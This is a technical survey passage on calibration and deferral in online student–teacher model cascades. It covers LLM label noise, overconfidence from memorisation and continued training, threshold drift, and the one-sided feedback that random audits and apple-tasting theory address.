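Language models' labeling errors are less uniform than random label flips. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated noise with the errors the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 made when labeling SemEval, a dataset of semantic relationships. About half the labels were wrong in each case. The simulated errors were spread about equally over the classes, while the model's error rate varied widely from class to class and its wrong labels tended to be related to the right ones. The pattern looked similar for three language models.

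Khan and Misri found a weaker version of the same tendency. They had a second model, from another family, label their 1,065 test examples, and it disagreed with the existing labels on 3.5% of them. In 16 of the 33 disagreements on questions with named options, the second model chose the easily confused option, against about nine expected by chance. A stricter definition of "easily confused" reduced the 16 to 11, so the sample is too small to show how strong the tendency is.

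Different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between pairs of models on questions that both got wrong, with higher agreement between accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. This agreement suggests that the errors are unlikely to be random, but it doesn't show that a model repeats an error across similar inputs, which a student would need to learn the error.

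The mixture of errors depends on the task and the prompt. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examined models that mark the names of entities in text. On one dataset with only two types of entity, most errors were names the model missed. On another, the mixture varied widely with the prompt, and for many prompts a large share of the errors were names assigned to the wrong type.

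Some tests found little structure in models' errors or disagreements with annotators. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) used a language model to classify uses of the English verb "consider" and found 14 errors in one task and 12 in another, which did not cluster by decade. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether a model's disagreement with human annotators depended on the annotators' demographic group. None of its 21 tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing, although on one dataset the model disagreed with 38% of the labels from Black annotators and with 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. These groups describe the annotators, so the result doesn't contradict the finding about how dialect affects ratings.

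*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates errors caused by a task's ambiguity from errors specific to the model, which it calls random. In a cascade, however, the student learns from only one teacher, so errors specific to that teacher could be the most systematic of all. None of these studies measured how many of a model's errors fall on recognisable groups of inputs that it gets wrong more often than right, so the share of errors that a student would learn as correct is unknown.

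### Memorised labels and overconfidence

So far the student has learned how often each label occurs among similar posts. A large network can instead fit every training label separately, including the wrong ones. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, analyse the extreme case, in which the training data contain exactly one label for every possible input and the network reproduces every label. The network's confidence is then 1 on every input, so its calibration error equals its error rate.

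If labels are flipped at random with r = 0.15 and each post's true class is certain, a student that learns the label frequencies is always right but has a confidence of only 0.85, so it defers every post at a threshold of 0.90. A student that memorises the labels is right 85% of the time but has a confidence of 1, so it defers nothing at any threshold. Its right and wrong answers also have the same score, so the score can't be used to tell them apart. This is a limiting case because a real stream keeps bringing new posts, but Feng and colleagues observed movement towards it on CIFAR images. Test accuracy peaked early and then fell, even when they gave the training method the exact flip rates to correct for.

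Networks usually learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual labels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) measured how often a network's predictions matched the wrong labels on mislabelled training images from CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The match rate fell at first, as the network learned patterns that contradicted those labels, and then rose to 100% as it memorised them. Early stopping ends training before the network memorises the wrong labels. This helps a cascade because the student is then underconfident, which a lower threshold can often correct, instead of overconfident in a way that no threshold can repair.

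Calibration can worsen while test accuracy holds steady, so accuracy is not always a good guide to when to stop training. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to distinguish 2,800 photographs of cats from 2,800 of dogs, and added 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. Small or shallow networks became worse at cats and dogs as they memorised the cars, while larger, deeper convolutional networks did best after memorising every car. But they measured errors, not confidence. Khan and Misri trained Laya on 143 examples with unaltered labels, first for 4 passes and then for 54. Accuracy rose from 74.3% to 76.2%, a difference that could be chance, while calibration error rose from 6.7% to 20.6%. An online student is in a similar position early in a stream, when it has few labels to train on.

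Soft labels reduce the damage from memorisation. The student trains on the teacher's probability for every class instead of on a single class. If the teacher gives "hateful" a probability of 0.85, the student minimises its loss by also giving it 0.85, so its confidence ends at 0.85 even if it memorises the example perfectly. Feng and colleagues tested a similar approach by giving each CIFAR-10 image up to ten noisy labels. The accuracy of the noise-correcting method rose steadily with the number of labels, and its calibration error was markedly lower than that of a method trained only on the correctly labelled images.

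A teacher that outputs only yes or no supplies hard labels. To get soft labels, the operator would have to read the teacher's token probabilities or query it repeatedly. Neither method helps when the teacher gives a wrong answer with high probability, because the student learns to do the same.

Label smoothing, which needs nothing from the teacher, spreads a small share ε of each training target evenly over all classes. With two classes, this turns q into q(1 − ε) + ε/2, which is the formula for random flips with r = ε/2. Smoothing therefore caps confidence just as random noise does, and according to the formula it should not change the ranking.

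*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) found that, in practice, label smoothing consistently made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones across a range of large-scale tasks and networks. The paper traces this to the training gradients, which suppress the largest logit more when the prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong. Smoothing can thus reduce overconfidence and still make a deferral rule worse. Uniformly random label flips give a network the same training targets on average as smoothing does, so a real student's ranking may not survive them as well as the formula suggests.

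### Random labels on CIFAR-100

In their label-noise experiment on CIFAR-100, Jitkrittum and colleagues drew the random labels uniformly from all 100 classes. They compared 0, 10 and 25 noisy classes, using an 8-layer residual network as the student and a 14-layer one as the teacher. They trained the learned deferral rules on 5,000 held-out images. The inputs to these rules were the student's ten largest probabilities, its entropy and its predicted class.

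Random labels carry no information about the image, so in Jitkrittum and colleagues' analysis both networks have about a 1 in 100 chance of being right on images from a noisy class. A student that learned this would have accurately low confidence on those images. As with the ambiguous posts in the forum example, a confidence threshold would defer them without improving accuracy.

When 25 classes are noisy, the noisy images make up a quarter of the balanced test set. If the student had its lowest confidence on all of them, an operator who could defer 25% of the images would use every deferral on them and gain almost nothing. The actual confidence ranking was less extreme, but the learned rules still did better than confidence-based deferral because they could leave images with extremely low confidence to the student and defer others on which the teacher had an advantage.

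The advantage persisted in a test with 25 noisy classes and a cascade of three networks, which had 8, 14 and 32 layers. Every rule's accuracy stayed between about 43% and 51% in that test. The advantage also appeared on a version of Mini-ImageNet, another set of photographs, with a noise rate of 60%. Jitkrittum and colleagues used this version as an example of real label noise, and their student and teacher were 10-layer networks of different widths.

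In an online cascade, a teacher whose labels are erratic may still be right 70% of the time. Deferring to it helps if the student is less accurate than that, but hurts if the student has averaged out the teacher's errors. If the teacher is consistently wrong, the student's confidence is high and the system may not defer at all. The CIFAR-100 experiment covers neither case because its two networks were equally poor at predicting the noisy classes.

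## How updating the student changes what its confidence means

Even when every label from the teacher is correct, a confidence of 0.90 can correspond to a different accuracy after each update. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at 0.90 on Monday because the student is right on 95% of the posts that score above it. By Friday, updates have changed the student's parameters, and different posts score above the threshold. The threshold is still 0.90, but the student may now be right on 98% of the posts above it or on 85%.

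Some drift is harmless. A student that has improved should be more confident, and if its confidence and accuracy rise together, a fixed threshold just lets it answer more posts. Drift becomes a problem when confidence changes but accuracy doesn't, or when the two change by different amounts on different kinds of posts.

### Changes of scale and changes of order

For a forum post, let z be the student's logit for "not hateful" minus its logit for "hateful". The student answers "not hateful" if z is positive and "hateful" if z is negative, and its confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−|z|)). Its confidence is 0.90 when z is 2.20 or −2.20.

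If an update doubles every z, a post with a z of 1.5 moves to 3.0, and the student's confidence in its answer rises from 0.82 to 0.95. The post crosses the threshold of 0.90 although no prediction has changed. An update that adds the same amount to every z has a different effect:

| z before the update | Confidence before | After doubling z | After adding 1.5 to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
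| −2.0 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

Doubling every z keeps the posts in the same order of confidence. The student now answers three of the four posts instead of one, but an operator could undo this exactly by raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.988. Adding 1.5 to every z moves the second post, the only one the student calls hateful, from second place to last. No threshold on the new scores can restore the old order, though subtracting 1.5 from every z would. If an update shifts z by different amounts for different posts, subtracting a single fixed number can't undo it.

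### An untrained start

Before any training, z is close to zero for every post, so the student's confidence is about 0.5 and it defers every post. This is safe, but the risk begins when the student trains on its first few labels.

This stream has 7.95 ordinary posts for every hateful one, so the chance that the first 8 posts include no hateful one is 0.888⁸, or about 39%. For the first 16 posts, it is about 15%. Nie and colleagues list 8 and 16 as the cache sizes for their logistic regression and BERT-base on this stream. In another 39% of cases, the first 8 posts include exactly one hateful post, so the student has a single example of hate speech to learn from.

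A student trained only on "not hateful" labels can reduce its loss on all of them by raising z for every post. In the simplest possible student, z is one adjustable constant that starts at zero. After five steps of gradient descent with a step size of 1, its confidence is 0.83. After ten steps it is 0.91, and with a threshold of 0.90 the student marks every post "not hateful" without consulting the teacher. The correct constant for this stream is ln 7.95, or 2.07, which gives a confidence of 0.888, below the threshold. A real student also has weights for individual words, so its confidence varies from post to post, but its training data has no examples that would teach it which words should lower z.

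Once hateful posts enter the training set, the constant falls again. Early imbalance therefore mainly shifts z. This shift raises confidence in "not hateful" and lowers confidence in "hateful", which changes the order of posts by confidence.

Nie and colleagues reduce the risk of a bad start by sending early inputs straight to the teacher. In one run on film reviews, the teacher handled all of the first 160. Those reviews are half positive and half negative, so a first batch of 8 has less than a 1% chance of containing only one class. On the forum, 160 posts would include about 18 hateful ones on average. If the student becomes confident before enough hateful posts arrive, it stops deferring and no longer receives the labels that would correct it.

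### Growth in the scale of the logits

Neural classifiers usually train on the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right label. For an ordinary post, this loss is 0.20 at a z of 1.5 and 0.05 at a z of 3.0. The student's answer is correct in both cases, but increasing z still lowers the loss, so training continues to push z up. If the student already classifies every training post correctly, multiplying all its weights by a number above 1 always reduces the loss further.

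*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that in logistic regression, when a linear boundary can separate the training classes perfectly, the weights grow to infinity while their direction settles on the boundary with the widest margin. The predictions therefore stabilise, but confidence keeps rising towards 1. The weights grow more slowly over time because the gradient shrinks as confidence approaches 1.

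Small training sets make perfect separation easy. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) discusses separable data with more input features than examples, where infinitely many directions classify every training example correctly but only some of them work well on new data. A logistic regression that represents posts by thousands of word counts is almost always in this position after 8 posts. Its perfect accuracy on those posts is enough to keep the weights growing, but it is little evidence that the model will classify the next post correctly.

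Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made the gap between confidence and accuracy widely known in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 and found that, late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its negative log-likelihood on the same test images got worse. The network was choosing the correct label more often but assigning worse probabilities. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

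Much of this overconfidence came from the overall scale of the logits. For a network of the same depth on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, reduced expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. But the network had finished training, and the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the result doesn't show that one temperature would keep working while training continued.

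Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in newer models. They tracked a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on photographs, and the language model Llama 3 8B on school science questions. In all three, calibration error reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, calibration was best after 60 passes over the data and worse at 40 or 200, so a threshold chosen at any of these points would have been wrong at the others.

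Xie and colleagues also split the CIFAR-10 images into certain and uncertain groups by the network's confidence at pass 60. By the end of ordinary training, the uncertain group's average confidence had risen almost to that of the certain group. This could be pure scaling, since multiplying logits by a large number pushes all confidences towards 1 without changing their order. Even so, it makes thresholds harder to use, because the scores an operator needs to tell apart now differ only in the third or fourth decimal place.

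### Repeated passes over a small buffer

An online student often trains on the same posts many times. Nie and colleagues train BERT-base for five passes in batches of 8, so one update on 16 posts takes ten gradient steps. If the training set kept all earlier posts and each update made five passes, the student would have trained on the first post 500 times after 100 updates. Such repetition can greatly worsen calibration while barely changing accuracy, as happened in Khan and Misri's run with 54 passes.

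This may be partly because later passes contain little new information. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a language model on material it has already learned tends to make it overconfident. Training the student again on a buffer of posts it has already fitted plausibly has a similar effect, although the paper is about knowledge acquired before fine-tuning.

Ordinary fine-tuning can greatly affect calibration even without a small buffer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six language models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on average, and expected calibration error rose by 13.1%.

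These calibration figures don't show whether the order of the answers changed. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measures order directly. It fine-tunes six language models on translation, question answering and mathematics, and tests 12 confidence scores on each model and task, giving 216 combinations. For each, it computes how much average quality improves when the least confident outputs are rejected first. A value of 1 means the improvement is as large as a perfect ordering would give, and 0 means it is no better than rejecting outputs at random.

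After fine-tuning, the ranking was worse in 112 combinations, 43 of them by a statistically significant amount, and better in 104, 47 of them significantly. The ranking measure fell by as much as 0.290 from one pass to the next. An operator therefore can't assume that an update will leave the ranking unchanged, or predict whether it will get better or worse.

The comparison with the original model exaggerates the problem for a student already in use, because the confidence of a model that hasn't yet learned the task may mean little. Between the first pass and the last, the ordering got worse in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two of those declines were significant. The models also wrote free text, for which confidence depends on the probabilities of many tokens, so a two-class classifier might behave differently.

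### Forgetting older inputs

Training a network on new inputs can make it perform worse on older ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If a forum's discussion shifts from football to an election, updates on election posts may make the student less accurate on football posts. Its confidence on football posts may also fall, but not necessarily by the same amount as its accuracy.

In *MT-CC*, Yun, Choi and Han (2026) measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in networks that learn new classes in stages. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, ten classes at a time, and kept 2,000 older images to train on alongside the new ones, a method called replay. The gap generally widened from stage to stage, at different rates for different groups of classes. After all ten stages, it was larger for older groups than for the newest.

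They also compared the final network, which had trained in stages, with one trained on all 100 classes together. Overconfidence grew with the gap between the two largest logits only in the network trained in stages. Forgetting therefore harmed calibration most on the predictions that a confidence rule is least likely to defer.

Keeping more old data helped but did not solve the problem. Yun and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet with three sizes of replay memory:

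| Images kept for replay | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 32.9% | 30.0% |
| 10,000 | 41.2% | 22.5% |
| 20,000 | 49.5% | 16.4% |

Serra and Buettner (2025), in *DATS*, found that networks of this kind were much more confident on the newest classes than on earlier ones. That can be appropriate, since accuracy is usually higher on the newest classes too. But when they computed the best temperature for each group of classes separately, it varied among the older groups and was lower for the most recent. Correcting the scores would therefore mean dividing different groups' logits by different numbers, which changes the order of inputs across groups. With one shared temperature, calibration on some groups was worse than with no correction.

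A stream of forum posts changes less than the data in these tests, because its two classes stay fixed and only topics and vocabulary shift. Pre-training also seems to help. Yun and colleagues used a large pre-trained vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and got 91.0% accuracy with a calibration error of only 6.2%. BERT-base is also pre-trained, but a logistic regression is trained from scratch.

Language models can lose calibration while keeping their skills. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports that a model trained to use software tools kept its capability after further training on science questions, but was left with a calibration error of 0.513, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. The model wrote its confidence as a number in its answer, so the result may not carry over to softmax probabilities. The same caveat applies to *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning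 Rates* (2026), which suggests that the way an operator runs updates matters. On one training task, standard fine-tuning raised the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, by 14.7 points. Adapting the learning rate to the loss limited the increase to 9.1 points.

### A calibrator fitted to an earlier student

Recalibrating the student once does not prevent drift. Suppose an operator finds that the student is overconfident and fits a temperature of 1.5. A post with a z of 1.5 then gets a corrected z of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.73. If later updates double the student's logits without improving its accuracy, the same post has a raw z of 3.0 and a corrected z of 2.0, and its confidence rises to 0.88. The temperature should now be 3.0, but the calibrator still divides by 1.5. Any other correction that takes the student's probabilities as input, including a correctness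 predictor, can go out of date in the same way.

Guo and colleagues state that temperature scaling and similar methods assume that the network's parameters stay fixed while the operator fits the correction, and that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. *Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (2024) points out that the second assumption fails for a model that learns from a changing data stream.

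In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) measured how far the results of a fixed threshold can drift from their target when a language model keeps training. They used the threshold to select which labels were probable enough to include in a set of plausible answers, not to decide whether to defer. They chose it on held-out examples so that the set would contain the true label 90% of the time, then fine-tuned the model on one task after another without changing the threshold.

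The experiments covered five models with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters on seven sequences of classification tasks. By the end of a sequence, the share of prediction sets that contained the true label had fallen by 20.6 percentage points on average, while accuracy had fallen by 5.4 points. In the most extreme case, with Llama 3 8B, the share fell from 92% to 61%, while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

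In one of their most striking examples, a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on the sentiment of film reviews, and the share of sets containing the true label fell from 87% to 34% on MNLI, an unrelated task about how two sentences are related. Accuracy on MNLI changed by only two points. The example is less informative than it looks, because the model started at 30% accuracy, no better than guessing among the three possible answers, and so had almost no skill to lose. The threshold also erred in the other direction later in the sequence, when every MNLI set contained the true label, well above the intended 90%. In a cascade, these errors would cause too few deferrals at some times and too many at others.

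Replaying earlier training data preserved accuracy better than it kept the threshold reliable. On a sequence that mixed several kinds of change, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell by 8.3 points without replay, and the share of its label sets that contained the right label fell by 33.1 points. Replaying 5% of the earlier data reduced these losses to 1.7 and 22.8 points. Refitting a threshold for each task after every update, on 200 labelled examples kept out of training, reduced the second loss to 1.8 points. This does not show that the probabilities kept their order, because a set with enough labels will always contain the right one.

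Fresh labels help recalibrate a student only if they come from inputs that represent what it will see and that it hasn't trained on. When Yun and colleagues fitted a temperature to the newest classes on ImageNet, calibration error across all classes barely changed. It fell from 30.0% to 29.7% with a memory of 5,000 replay images and rose slightly with the two larger memories. Serra and Buettner note that replay images are also a poor choice for calibration, because the network has already trained on them. A student will usually be more confident on posts in its training buffer than on new posts, so a calibrator fitted to the buffer would correct by the wrong amount.

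### Changes in the stream itself

The accuracy of answers above a fixed confidence threshold can also change when the student does not. Suppose the student is perfectly calibrated when there are 7.95 ordinary posts for every hateful one, and then a heated dispute brings the ratio down to 2. If the posts within each class look the same as before, the odds that any given post is ordinary fall by a factor of 7.95 / 2, or 3.98. A "not hateful" answer with confidence 0.90 used to have 9 to 1 odds of being right. Its odds are now 2.26 to 1, so it is right only 69% of the time. A "hateful" answer with confidence 0.80 is now right 94% of the time. The student still gives the first answer higher confidence, although the second is now much more likely to be right.

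New kinds of input have less predictable effects. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on ARC-Easy and three other question sets. The last column below is the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which equals the model's average confidence if it was overconfident throughout.

| Test questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
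|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 6.5% | 99% |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 6.7% | 99% |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 18.3% | 98% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 25.4% | 97% |

Accuracy fell by more than 20 points from the first set to the last, but average confidence fell by only about two. A rule with a fixed confidence threshold would have deferred hardly any more inputs. The results for SciQ show that a change of source doesn't always matter.

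In service, the student and the stream usually change together. Shihab and colleagues separate the two causes by inserting an intermediate step. For a fixed threshold q, let F(student, stream) be the share of true labels whose negative log-probability is at most q. Then

|F(old, old) − F(new, new)| ≤ |F(old, old) − F(new, old)| + |F(new, old) − F(new, new)|

The first term on the right is the effect of updating the student, measured on the old inputs. The second is the effect of changing the inputs, measured with the new student. An operator who has kept some labelled posts out of training can estimate the first term by running both versions of the student on those posts. To estimate the second, the operator needs labels for a random sample of recent posts, including those the student was confident enough to answer itself.

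## Why confident mistakes go uncorrected

An online cascade gets a label for a post only when the teacher sees it. If the student confidently marks a hateful post "not hateful", the cascade doesn't send the post to the teacher, so the next update has no new evidence against that answer and the operator's records contain no sign of an error.

Some confident mistakes disappear anyway, because the student uses the same parameters for every post. Suppose a new insult, spelled like an ordinary word, appears in 200 posts. If the student defers ten of them, the teacher's labels for those ten may lower the student's confidence on the rest. If all 200 score above the threshold, the student never gets a label for the insult, and repeated training on older posts may raise its confidence further. The operator would see fewer deferrals, just as if the student were improving.

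### What deferral does to the data

Suppose the student keeps 8,000 of 10,000 posts and gets 5% of them wrong. It defers the other 2,000 to the teacher, and would have gotten 30% of those wrong. If the teacher is always right, the operator can use its labels to count the 600 errors the student would have made on the deferred posts, but not the 400 errors that reached users, because the teacher didn't label those posts. The student's error rate is 30% on the labelled posts but 10% on the whole stream.

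The same selection distorts what the student learns. Suppose 100 posts contain the word "trash". In 80 of them it plainly refers to rubbish collection, and the student classifies those itself. Of the 20 it defers, ten are hateful. In the training data, half the posts with the word are therefore hateful, compared with a tenth in the stream. A flexible model could learn which contexts matter, but a logistic regression with one weight per word will tend to overestimate how strongly "trash" indicates hate.

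A calibrator fitted to deferred posts has a worse problem, because with a confidence threshold of 0.80 it has no examples from the range in which the student answers alone. Suppose the student's confidence matches its accuracy up to 0.80, but only 95% of its answers at 0.99 confidence are right. A temperature fitted to the deferred posts would be 1, which leaves the overconfident scores unchanged. Nie and colleagues train their correctness predictor only on inputs for which they called the teacher, so it too has to extrapolate to most of the posts that the students keep.

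### Checking a random sample

The operator can break the loop by sending a small random sample of confident answers to the teacher. Checking 2% of the 8,000 kept posts yields 160 labels and reveals 8 errors on average. The standard error of the estimated error rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 160), or 1.7 percentage points. If the check finds 8 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5% to 9.5%, so the kept posts could contain from about 200 to 760 errors.

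These checks add 8% to the 2,000 teacher calls the cascade already makes. They would reveal a collapse in accuracy but would not reliably reveal a smaller change. If the error rate doubled to 10% in the next 10,000 posts, the expected number of visible errors would rise from 8 to 16. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of nearly 5 from chance alone, so the operator could easily miss the change. Halving the standard error takes four times as many checks.

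Rare kinds of mistake are even harder to catch. At a checking rate of 2%, a particular mistake occurs 50 times on average before the teacher sees it, and it must occur about 150 times for there to be a 95% chance that the teacher has seen it at least once. All these figures assume that the teacher's labels are right, since a fallible teacher will also contradict some correct answers.

### Weighting the checked posts

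Kept posts make up 80% of the stream but only 7% of the labels, so the training set is unrepresentative even with the 160 checked posts added to the 2,000 deferred ones. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by giving each labelled post a weight of 1/π, where π is the probability that the teacher would label it. Deferred posts (π = 1) get a weight of 1, and kept posts (π = 0.02) get a weight of 50.

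| Group | Posts | Labels | Visible errors | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 2,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Kept | 8,000 | 160 | 8 | 50 | 400 |

The weighted total is 1,000 errors in 10,000 posts, which is the true rate of 10%. Without weights, the estimate would be 608 errors in 2,160 posts, or 28%. The method works for any loss ℓ, including the one the student trains on, because a post contributes ℓ/π with probability π and nothing otherwise, which makes its expected contribution ℓ.

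Large weights increase the variance. If the system decides on each check independently, the variance of the weighted total is the sum of ℓ²(1 − π)/π over all posts. The 400 errors among the kept posts each contribute 0.98/0.02 = 49, for a variance of 19,600 and a standard deviation of 140 errors. For an average over the whole stream, a common rule of thumb is to estimate the effective number of labels by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. By that measure, the 2,160 labels give about as precise an average as 249 equally weighted ones.

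Dividing the number of observed mistakes by the checking rate p gives an estimate of the true number, W. In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) bound the error of this estimate. The main term of the bound is √(W/p) multiplied by factors that grow very slowly. Here, √(W/p) is √(400/0.02) = 141. The bound holds at all points in the stream simultaneously, even if later inputs depend on the system's earlier answers, but it requires each decision to check to be random and independent of the input and everything that came before.

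Variance also affects training. In a batch with one checked post and seven deferred ones, the checked post has seven times the weight of the others combined. If the teacher mislabels it, that error counts 50 times. Capping the weights at 10 would reduce the variance, but the 8,000 kept posts would then count as only 1,600. Checking more posts reduces both problems. The operator can also check suspicious kinds of post more often, as long as the system records each post's π when it makes the decision. Under a fixed threshold with no random checks, π is zero for every kept post, so there are no teacher labels for those posts to reweight.

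### The random jump in online cascade learning

Nie and colleagues' algorithm also jumps to the teacher at random, which produces labels for posts that a student might have kept. The system can jump before running each student, with probability β. In their pseudocode, β decays after every input. These labels have the same weight in training as any others.

For the forum posts, they list a decay factor of 0.97 for the jump before the logistic regression and 0.90 for the one before BERT-base. They don't give a starting value. If β starts at 1, the largest possible value, the expected number of jumps before the logistic regression is

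1 + 0.97 + 0.97² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.97) ≈ 33

The second jump adds at most two random labels, because it applies only to posts that the logistic regression has already deferred. The total is therefore about 35 random labels in a test stream of 5,352 posts, almost all of them at the start. After the first 200 posts, the expected number of further jumps is 0.08. Across all the experiments, the factors range from 0.80 to 0.99, which gives between 5 and 100 jumps at a single level, however long the stream is.

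A decay applied once per update would last longer, but it fits the results from Nie and colleagues poorly. If β started at 1 and the system updated the logistic regression after every 8 labels, the jumps alone would result in about 800 teacher calls over the forum stream. Nie and colleagues describe a run with a budget of 507 calls, so the decay in that run must have been faster unless β started well below 1.

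So the random calls come when they are least useful for catching the student's confident mistakes. An untrained student defers nearly every post anyway, which may be why the results were "notably robust" to changes in β. By the time the student labels most posts itself, the random calls have stopped. Spreading the 35 calls evenly would check about one post in 150, but at an error rate of 5% they would reveal fewer than two errors on average. An effective audit needs more random calls as well as later ones.

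The jump comes from DAgger, a 2011 method for training a program to imitate an expert. DAgger also lets the expert take over with a probability that can shrink to zero. But its expert labels every situation that arises, including those the learner handled alone, so the learner still gets corrections after the takeovers stop. In the cascade, the teacher provides labels only when it answers.

This difference also limits Nie and colleagues' proof that their algorithm's average regret approaches zero. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. The proof requires updating the students on every input with the gradient of the loss, which depends on the label. When a student answers a post itself, the system has no label and cannot compute the gradient. The theorem therefore covers only learning with full feedback, which the cascade does not receive.

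### Apple tasting

Learning theorists study one-sided feedback as the apple-tasting problem, which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced. A learner has to taste or discard each apple in a sequence. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner discovers an apple's condition only by tasting it. Forum moderators who review only flagged posts face the same problem, since they find the classifier's false alarms but not the hate speech it missed. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) treats apple tasting as one case of a wider family of problems, in which a graph specifies which losses each action reveals.

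Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the original result. Take a deterministic learner that sees every label and makes at most M₊ false positives and M₋ false negatives. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long convert it into a randomised learner for one-sided feedback that makes at most

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

mistakes on average over T inputs. A rough argument explains the square root. If the learner tests a share p of the inputs it would otherwise discard, the tests cause at most pT extra mistakes. Each of the M₋ errors that nobody would notice recurs about 1/p times before a test catches it. The sum pT + M₋/p is smallest at p = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T·M₋).

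With 10,000 inputs, M₊ = 20 and M₋ = 4, a learner that sees every label makes at most 24 mistakes. Under one-sided feedback, the bound rises to 420 even with the best p, which is 0.02, and 400 of that is due to the four unnoticed errors.

The number of mistakes depends on which prediction hides the feedback. Suppose only one item in an unlimited set is good and the learner doesn't know which. With full feedback, it can discard every item until it discards the good one, and that single mistake identifies the item. Under apple tasting, the learner gets feedback only on items it tastes, so discarding the good item reveals nothing. Raman and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes then grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds. If instead only one item is bad, the learner can taste everything until it finds that item, so it makes at most one mistake.

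These results assume that some rule available to the learner labels every input correctly. Raman and colleagues extend the theory to noisy labels, which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long had left as an open question. They measure the richness of the set of rules by its Littlestone dimension L. This is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some rule is perfect and the learner sees every label. With noisy labels, they bound the learner's regret, which is its excess error over the best fixed rule as judged by those same labels. The lowest achievable regret over T inputs is at least √(LT/8) and at most 3√(LT log T), so the average regret per input falls to zero as T grows if L is finite. But if the teacher is biased, a learner could achieve low regret by reproducing that bias.

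*Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) classifies apple tasting as an "easy" partial-feedback problem, meaning that regret grows only as √T. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) lets the learner choose the order in which it handles a known set of inputs, as a moderation system could with a backlog of posts.

### Labels that arrive only on deferral

Gangrade and colleagues study a setting closer to a cascade, in which a small device either answers a request or passes it to a larger model, and gets a label only when it passes the request on. The learner chooses among N fixed classifiers, each of which may answer or abstain. It is compared with the classifier that abstains least often among those that make no mistakes on the stream. At least one classifier makes no mistakes, because the set includes one that always abstains.

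Their basic algorithm starts with N classifiers. When all the remaining classifiers agree on an input, it gives their answer. When they disagree, it defers with probability p, receives the label and permanently removes every classifier that was wrong; otherwise, it gives the answer of one of the remaining classifiers. Over T inputs, random deferrals add about pT to the total number of deferrals, and the number of mistakes is proportional to 1/p. With p = √(N/T), both excess deferrals and mistakes grow roughly as √(NT).

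No algorithm can improve much on this trade-off as T grows. Gangrade and colleagues construct pairs of streams that a learner can tell apart only by deferring. Their lower bound implies that, with 10,000 inputs, a learner that averages 100 excess deferrals on one stream must average at least 18 mistakes on the other. If it averages only 50 excess deferrals, the minimum rises to 36 mistakes.

The upper bounds are much looser. For ten classifiers and p = 0.02, the bound on mistakes at 95% confidence is about 27,000, more than the number of inputs. The natural alternative combines the penalties for deferrals and checked mistakes into one loss and corrects for the checking rate. Under standard analysis, its worst case grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T, where T is the number of inputs. For 10,000 inputs, these are 464 and 100, before constants.

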